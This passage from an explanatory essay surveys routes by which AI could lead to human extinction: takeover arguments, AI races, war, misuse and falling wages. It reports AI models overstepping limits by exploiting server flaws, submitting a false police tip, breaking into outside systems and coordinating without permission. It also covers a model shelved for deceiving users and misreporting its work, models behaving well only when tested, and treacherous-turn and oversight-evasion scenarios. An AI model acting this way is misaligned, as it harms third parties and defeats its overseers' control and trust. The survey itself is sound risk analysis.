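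None of these reasons is about people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that the conflict arises because people own the computers and control the off switch. An AI could come to treat people as competitors for resources or as a threat to its plans without any ill will towards them. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI might be trying to defeat the people who want to contain it, unlike radioactive contamination from an ordinary industrial disaster, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

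However, instrumental convergence shows only that power would be useful for many goals, not that seizing it would be the best plan. Most people could use more money, but they don't rob banks, because they think it wrong or expect to get caught. An AI could likewise have values that rule out a takeover, or face monitoring that makes an attempt too risky. A system that cares only about its current conversation would gain nothing from owning a power station. Carlsmith accepts that the argument applies only to agents that plan in certain ways, and thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem.

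Commercial pressure makes this way of avoiding the danger less likely. Companies want AI workers that can pursue a firm's interests for weeks at a time, often at the expense of rival firms, and this requires the kind of long-range planning in which instrumental reasoning applies. Cappelen and colleagues also consider an AI that has no interest in people and leaves the Earth without harming anyone. They argue that companies would then try to build one that stayed and did useful work.

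### Would trade pay better than conquest?

Another objection is that AI systems will want resources but won't fight for them, because war uses up resources and its outcome is uncertain, while people have factories, land and labour to offer in trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that whether AI systems would fight depends on the law. If people can freely delete or retrain an AI, it has little to lose by resisting, and people who expect resistance have a strong reason to strike first. If the AI can own property and enforce contracts, both sides have something to gain from keeping the peace.

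Suppose peaceful trade would give an AI 40% of the world's resources for certain, while an attempted conquest would give it everything if it won and nothing if it lost. An AI that cared only about maximising its expected share would trade as long as its chance of winning was below 40%. The objection is therefore strongest while AI and humanity are fairly evenly matched. If the AI later becomes strong enough to be sure of winning, it would trade only for nearly everything, unless it also values honouring its agreements or cares little about the last few per cent.

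Carlsmith doubts that people could share power for long with AI systems they can no longer correct. Systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase their share, and living alongside people would give them chances to do so. Cappelen and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights. They also suggest that a completely dominant AI might tolerate people, since by then people would pose no threat and their only drawback would be the resources they used.

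### Evidence from recent incidents

Current AI systems sometimes ignore limits to finish a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four types of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites (some belonging to US government agencies), getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal.

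Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw on the university's server, and used it to complete its calculations. Another model, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in but did not mention submitting forms, and Anthropic believes the model was making up example content and did not intend to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the incident for more than two months. The company describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

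Anthropic had disclosed more serious cases earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. Unlike the o3 snapshots, the models in the first three incidents reported had been through safety training, but they ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for the public.

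These incidents support a narrow version of the instrumental argument, in which a system treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task. They are poor evidence for the broader version, because the models stopped once they had finished a calculation or passed a test, and none is known to have gathered resources for later use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which separately reviews the company's recent internal tests, reports no case in which a model broke out of a properly contained environment to reach outside systems, though models did exploit containers that people had misconfigured.

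The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts published in February, concluded that AI systems were not yet capable enough for humans to lose control of them, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would pass the tests meant to catch it.

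### One dominant AI or many

In the classic takeover story, a single system becomes far more capable than everyone else. Bostrom suggested that a misaligned AI might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people only when it was strong enough to win. It would cooperate at first because people would correct it if it behaved badly. He called this a treacherous turn. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of good intentions, since a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would have acted alike.

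In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) give the best-known recent version. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, and that training an AI to achieve a result does not make it desire that result. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to desire sweet food and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect a superintelligence to have strange preferences that no one could predict from its training. Very few such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people, so the superintelligence would put the Earth's matter and energy to other uses, and everyone would die. They add that developers could not learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

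This argument leads more directly to extinction than any of the others here, and it depends heavily on the comparison with evolution. Carlsmith finds the comparison worrying but notes that chimpanzees had no influence over the process that produced humans, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI. Developers can inspect, test and retrain a model thousands of times before it is dangerous. The main dispute is whether what they learn from weak models will still apply to a superintelligence, and experiments on weak models cannot fully settle it.

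Other writers think a takeover would not require a superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with ordinary human abilities could win if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Like the estimate of automated researchers by Chan and colleagues, this one would fail if human-level AI were very expensive to run.

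People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky argues that AI systems integrated into the whole economy could find human allies or hide their activity inside normal business until they had computers of their own. He also doubts that AI systems owned by rival companies would keep each other in check, because they might have more in common with each other than with their owners. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Cold Takes assumes that the systems are hostile and coordinate, and asks only whether they would win. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did coordinate without permission, but they all came from one company and were working on similar tests. Karnofsky also counts it as defeat if AI systems enslave or confine people, so even a convincing case for defeat would not establish that humans would go extinct.

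Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how many AI systems might fail together without a common plan. Training tries out many strategies and keeps those that perform well. Some of these may be strategies for gaining influence, since performing well while people are watching helps a system gain it. Society then comes to rely on such systems in business, government and the military. People fix the small failures that occur, but during a war, a major cyberattack or some other crisis, a few systems may start acting for themselves. The disruption could then make it worthwhile for others to follow, until so many have failed at once that people cannot regain control. Christiano compares this to a revolution or a coup, which may begin when enough people see that others are already taking part.

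The same essay also describes a scenario in which no system seeks power. AI is much better at improving what people can measure than at serving purposes that are hard to measure. Police forces can use it to reduce reported crime without making anyone safer, and companies can use it to raise recorded profits without creating anything of value. As AI takes over more decisions, the figures keep improving while the world becomes less like what people want. Attempts to correct this fail because each system is good at protecting its own figures, including by persuading people that all is well. Humanity could lose control without a conflict, and perhaps without noticing. The scenario gives no particular reason to expect that everyone would die, and it overlaps with the gradual disempowerment pathway.

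### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the case for expecting an AI takeover by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises hold.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
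| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of these systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
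| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure was a forecast of AI progress, which the 2021 report did not defend in detail. Carlsmith doubted the second premise mainly because collections of specialised tools might handle most tasks, so that nobody would need AI that makes its own plans. That now looks less likely, because companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise the result to 9.9%.

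Much of the argument depends on the third premise, to which Carlsmith gave a probability of only 40%. A system can be safe in practice without being perfectly aligned, as long as it does not seek power in the situations it meets, and its developers can restrict both its abilities and those situations. Carlsmith expected tests to reveal many problems, and thought successful deception was a fairly specific behaviour that people would be watching for. But developers may misjudge the safety of a useful product, or release it knowing the risk because competitors will release theirs. The reward-seeking results of Højmark and colleagues also suggest that good test scores may partly reflect a model's predictions of what its grader will reward.

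The fourth premise's threshold, a trillion dollars of damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought smaller accidents would come first and might provoke an adequate response, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. The incidents of 2026 have had some of this effect. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the US government responded by requiring AI companies to notify those affected and deal with such incidents. The fifth premise is again only 40% because the defeat of everyone on Earth goes far beyond a trillion-dollar disaster, and people would presumably be fighting back. The sixth leaves a small chance that a future shaped by AI systems would turn out well by some broader standard.

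In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Low and high guesses for each premise of the original argument had given results from about 1% to about 40%. Some critics think that splitting an argument into many steps makes any conclusion look improbable, because people hesitate to give any one step a very high probability. Carlsmith checked this with a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he didn't consider this much of a test because he had worked with the original six premises for so long. He was also uneasy that the story was "a very specific way things could go", and that most people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

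The product is a probability of permanent disempowerment, not of extinction. Carlsmith did not estimate the probability that AI systems in control of the world would kill everyone or let them die.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity might survive. Their argument for disaster has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one of these is false, and they describe four ways that could happen. In the first two, AI never becomes powerful enough, and in the other two it does but doesn't destroy us.

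- Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into dangerously powerful AI.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

These work like layers of protection, and disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident in at least some of these stories. That is a fair challenge to people who object that takeover scenarios are speculative, because stories of survival are speculative too. But the arithmetic does not show which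 figures are right, and someone who thinks alignment alone is 99% likely to succeed will get a probability of at most 1%, whatever figures they give the other layers.

Unlike Carlsmith's figures, those of Cappelen and colleagues cover the next few thousand years, not the period up to 2070, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. Their case against relying on oversight depends heavily on this long period, because people, off switches and monitoring software all fail occasionally, and small risks add up. For example, a hypothetical constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand. More capable AI could help make oversight safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when new dangers outpace new protections. Their argument is a serious one about the distant future but is weaker when applied to the next few decades.

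The technical plateau has lost much of its appeal as AI has improved. The cultural plateau, in which people ban further research, avoids the problems of aligning and supervising powerful AI, but it conflicts with ordinary safety work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody bans further research because the city survives, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They recommend using the accidents and near-misses that occur to win support for a ban, though they do not conclude that people should allow disasters to happen. Even public fear might not be enough to stop development, because a developer that stops gives up the rewards of powerful AI and still faces most of the danger from rivals that carry on.

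## How could a race between companies or states lead to extinction?

A developer that slows down for safety may lose to one that doesn't. This competition could lead to extinction in two ways. It could contribute to a catastrophe caused by AI, most likely because the AI is misaligned, by pushing developers to deploy systems they would otherwise have kept testing. It could also be a pathway in its own right if it leads to a war between states, fought with AI or over it, in which people kill each other on purpose.

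### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the first story mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

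A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little, but if μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

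Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

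se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams and e = μ = 1, each team sets its safety at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values, the chance of disaster is 80%. If μ is at least e times the number of teams, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

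| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Information about skill can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. When everyone's skill is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

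But knowing every team's skill sometimes reduces the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own skill and 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak, desperate team is then less likely to win.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. The model has a single race with one finishing line, its precautions do nothing except slow a team down, and it does not specify how many people a "disaster" would kill. It does show that the risk can be high even when every team wants to avoid disaster and chooses sensibly, given what the others are doing.

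### A game with two firms

In a smaller example of this trap, two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful firm wins the race and 30% if a fast firm wins. A fast firm always beats a careful one, and two firms that make the same choice are equally likely to win. Each firm values winning without a catastrophe at 1, losing without one at 0.5, and a catastrophe at 0.

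If both firms are careful, each has an even chance of winning, worth 1, or losing, worth 0.5, so the average payoff is 0.75 if there is no catastrophe. With a 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe, each firm's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. A firm that goes fast alone is certain to win if there is no catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding one falls to 0.7, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 1, or 0.70. The table shows a firm's expected payoff from each choice, first with losing worth 0.5 and then with losing worth 0.8.

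| Firm's choice | Losing worth 0.5, rival careful | Losing worth 0.5, rival fast | Losing worth 0.8, rival careful | Losing worth 0.8, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.675 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Fast | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

When losing is worth 0.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 0.525 each, less than if both had been careful. The chance of catastrophe also rises from 10% to 30%.

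If the value of losing rises to 0.8, perhaps because the winner will share the benefits, it becomes stable for both firms to be careful, since a firm that rushed while the other stayed careful would drop from 0.81 to 0.70. This holds whenever losing is worth more than about 0.56. However, it is still stable for both firms to rush, because a careful firm facing a fast one loses the race and is exposed to the fast firm's 30% risk anyway. Each firm therefore needs some assurance that the other will be careful.

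The firms also have to agree on how dangerous going fast is. If one of them believes the risk is 15%, it expects a payoff of 0.85 from going fast alone, so it will do so even when losing is worth 0.8. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which developers who are all trying to act responsibly disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one determines the outcome.

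### How AI companies behaved in September 2026

Developers sometimes choose caution despite competition. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety always involves a trade-off. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

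However, an assistant that misleads its users about its work is both a poor product and a risky one, so commercial interest and safety were largely aligned. They may conflict more when a model is dangerous because it is good at something. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI said on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find new security flaws and attack well-protected systems without human help.

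Also in September, Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. Firms in the two-firm game would do the same if they preferred that both be careful rather than both rush, but didn't want to slow down alone. A company near the front might also like a general slowdown because it would preserve its position.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not specify who chooses the auditors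 or what standards they apply.

An agreement can help firms out of the trap by making rushing less profitable or by giving each firm evidence that the others are being careful. The accord does little to make rushing less profitable because it has no penalties. Its audits could provide the evidence, but only if they are rigorous and rivals learn the results. The accord also doesn't limit the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same day, according to Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026), Trump insisted that the United States could not slow down because it was competing with China. All six companies are American, so even perfect compliance would not end that competition.

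### From rivalry to war

Nuclear peace has depended partly on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. From the 1960s, missile submarines were the best guarantee of this, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a history in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever struck first would destroy the other side and survive almost unharmed, so in a crisis each would be tempted to attack just because it feared the other was about to.

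*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that AI-based intelligence work could reveal the positions of warheads, mobile missiles and submarines. Even a false belief that a rival had this ability could lead a state to put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence.

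A state might also start a preventive war because it expects its rival to become unbeatable. States have done this before when they feared being overtaken, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would do it over AI. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might fail to stop a rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and neither would lightly attack the other for doing something that looks harmless.

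Those reasons would weaken if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it or China might risk one rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. A crisis could start in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. This is a problem for supporters of racing, because a state gives its rival more reason to attack as it shows more convincingly that it is about to win.

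War could also start without anyone deciding it was worth the risk. Drones and cyberweapons allow attacks that cross no obvious nuclear red line, but one of these attacks could still provoke a far larger response. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think or call each other, and a state falling behind may let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system, built to allow nuclear retaliation even if Soviet leaders had been killed, is a partial precedent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite experiments from 2024 in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation.

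AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile arsenals, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its systems. But AI could help monitor arms agreements, and it might make fewer mistakes than frightened people.

None of these routes requires a misaligned AI, but extinction would take much more than a great war. Governments usually fight to protect themselves and their people, and a conventional or nuclear war slows as the states fighting it collapse. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates war as the biggest threat among catastrophes that people cause with AI, though its ratings rest on intuition. Its illustrative story, the "60-Second War", adds drone swarms and engineered disease to nuclear weapons. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill people even in neutral and remote countries,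 and its weapons would probably have to keep killing after the governments that launched them had collapsed.

### AI that works as intended for people who want mass death

Solving alignment would not prevent every AI catastrophe, because an AI that does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to kill millions of people. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" contains the best-known argument about this danger, although it concerns technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

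Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing or global governance. He illustrates it with "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs require materials that are difficult and expensive to make, but Bostrom imagines that they had required only glass, metal and a battery. A government might have tried to keep the method secret, but students and foreign scientists would soon have worked it out, and someone would have used it to set off a bomb. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

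The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the small number of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million belongs to this group. If only a thousand specialists can build the weapon, the chance that any of them belongs to it is about one in ten thousand. If a hundred million people can build it, about ten of them will want to use it. The danger can therefore grow greatly as more people become able to build the weapon, even if no one's motives change.

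Martin fears that AI could automate research, allowing terrorist groups or even individuals to develop weapons quickly and in secret. The main near-term concerns in Martin's report are biological weapons and cyberattacks. The same tools can help defenders, and nobody knows which side will gain more. A race could increase the danger if companies skimp on safeguards against misuse or on protecting their models from theft.

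Bostrom's hypothesis is mostly about devastation short of extinction. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, which would leave almost seven billion people alive, though he mentions a separate version for existential catastrophes. Even in the pessimistic account of easy nukes, the destruction may stop once society has fallen so far that nobody can build another bomb. The knowledge would survive and could make later civilisations collapse too, without humanity going extinct.

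For misuse to kill everyone, somebody would also have to want all humans dead, which many of the motives on Bostrom's list, such as revenge, extortion and ideological hatred, do not require. That person would need a weapon that no defence could contain and that reached everybody, including the attacker's own allies. Destroying many cities in separate attacks would not be enough. Misuse is therefore a more plausible route to very large disasters than to extinction, unless AI makes a single attack far more complete than any possible now.

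### The case for racing

Supporters of a race accept much of this danger but think that losing would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their view from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. Many in the United States fear that an authoritarian China would use its victory to impose permanent totalitarian rule. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

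The Manhattan Project shows how powerful the fear of a rival's victory can be. Before the first test, physicists had to check whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and resolving the question would have taken ten more years. They might have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would. Some people now would accept worse odds with AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

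The other main argument is that a safer leader could protect everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large enough lead to use part of it for alignment work during an intelligence explosion, and then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, which gives this argument some support. Supporters also argue that alignment researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing AI development might also slow safety work.

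### The case against

A lead in AI makes the world safer only if whoever holds it uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on the American government making alignment a priority, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, no country would benefit from having built it first. The plan also relies on China accepting defeat without starting a war, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

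In response to the point about alignment research, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, each new model is at the frontier for half as long. Researchers then have half as much time to learn from it before a better one replaces it, and less safety work gets done by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. Much safety research consists of finding out when a model is too dangerous to use, which is of little value to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Other problems, such as preventing a war between the losers and the winner, are political, and faster AI development doesn't speed up legislation or diplomacy.

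They also doubt that a modest lead would be enough for domination, since rivals could steal models or sabotage data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a bigger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these points change the decision with a table like the one for the two firms. In the supporters' version, a prisoner's dilemma, both states race. The revised version lowers the value of racing and raises the value of joint restraint, because cooperation brings its own benefits. Joint restraint then becomes the best outcome and is stable, but a race is also stable if each state expects the other to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers to illustrate their judgements, which the table cannot prove. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that will race no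 matter what, but argue that states can influence what their rivals do.

China's intentions therefore matter. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence. They also note that the United States has loosened its own controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into a race by racing itself. But public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, and even if neither government is racing, the companies are already competing hard.

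The most persuasive point in the case against racing is that extinction would be as bad for the winner as for the loser, but the case does not show how likely extinction is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about catastrophes that would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad, and several of these would leave most people alive.

### Deterrence and cooperation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from racing, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that came close to building superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. If every state expected such sabotage, none would try to build superintelligence.

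The arrangement could buy time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If companies became good at stopping sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a government could launch one because it wrongly believed a rival was cheating. Deterrence also fails if one government doesn't believe the threat. The arrangement might therefore prevent a reckless race but create another route to nuclear war.

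An agreement to limit dangerous development would avoid that threat, but states would need ways to check compliance and punish cheating. Frontier AI still requires large clusters of computers, which are relatively easy to monitor, though better algorithms would gradually make this monitoring less effective too. Inspectors might also learn valuable secrets. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that revealing how close the competitors are could make them take more risks, whereas the two-firm game requires evidence only about their precautions.

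Rival states can sometimes cooperate without much trust. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to alignment. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a state that found a reliable way to align one would have good reason to share the method.

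## Could people be priced out of what they need to live?

People could in principle starve even if the world were at peace and AI systems did exactly what their owners asked. If machines did every job more cheaply than people, wages might fall below the cost of food and shelter, and anyone who owned nothing would have no other way to pay for them. *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* rules this out. Economists take the fall in wages more seriously, but much more would have to happen for everyone to die.

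### How wages could fall below subsistence

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett starts from a standard assumption, that in a competitive market a worker's wage equals the extra output one more worker adds. AGI that can replace people in every task works like an enormous increase in the number of workers. This need not lower wages if factories, tools and roads multiply equally fast, because each worker then has as much to work with as before. But investment can't create more land, and Barnett expects land and energy to limit growth eventually. The argument uses this formula for output:

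Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour (human or artificial), K is capital such as machinery and buildings, W is land and A is the level of technology. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while land and technology stay the same. Output rises about 500-fold, but the wage falls by half. Land rents also rise about 500-fold, so an hour's work buys a thousandth as much land as before. If instead AI workers multiply 1,000-fold before anyone builds new factories, the wage falls by 94%.

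Better technology can offset this. Doubling A would bring the wage in the first case back to its old level. But in this formula it also doubles rents, so an hour's work still buys only a thousandth as much land, and whether a worker can eat depends on how much food an acre yields. Technology also can't improve forever. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

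When wages fell below subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, some workers died, and the shortage of labour pushed wages up again. AGI would remove this check on wages, because firms could replace the missing workers with machines that might need less energy than a human body. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. But Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live, since they can also get money from investments, welfare payments and charity.

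### What happened to the horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers threatened by machines to horses after the arrival of the engine. Horses had fared well through earlier inventions. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. A new railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, but the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An economist in 1900 could have cited centuries of evidence that new technology always creates new work for horses.

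Cars, trucks and tractors ended this because together they could do nearly everything a working horse did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) puts the number below 3.4 million by 1958, a fall of about 87%. The cropland that fed these animals shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, as farmers switched to growing food and fibre for people. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but keeping a horse still cost more than its work was worth.

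Even so, horses did not die out. Olmstead and Rhode cite a count of 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States in 1999. The American Museum of Natural History's *An Enduring Bond* gives a world total of more than 58 million horses, which people now keep more for company and recreation than for work. Slaughter explains only part of the decline. By Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants slaughtered 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, and about 40% between 1948 and 1958. Much of the rest of the decline presumably came from owners not replacing animals that died.

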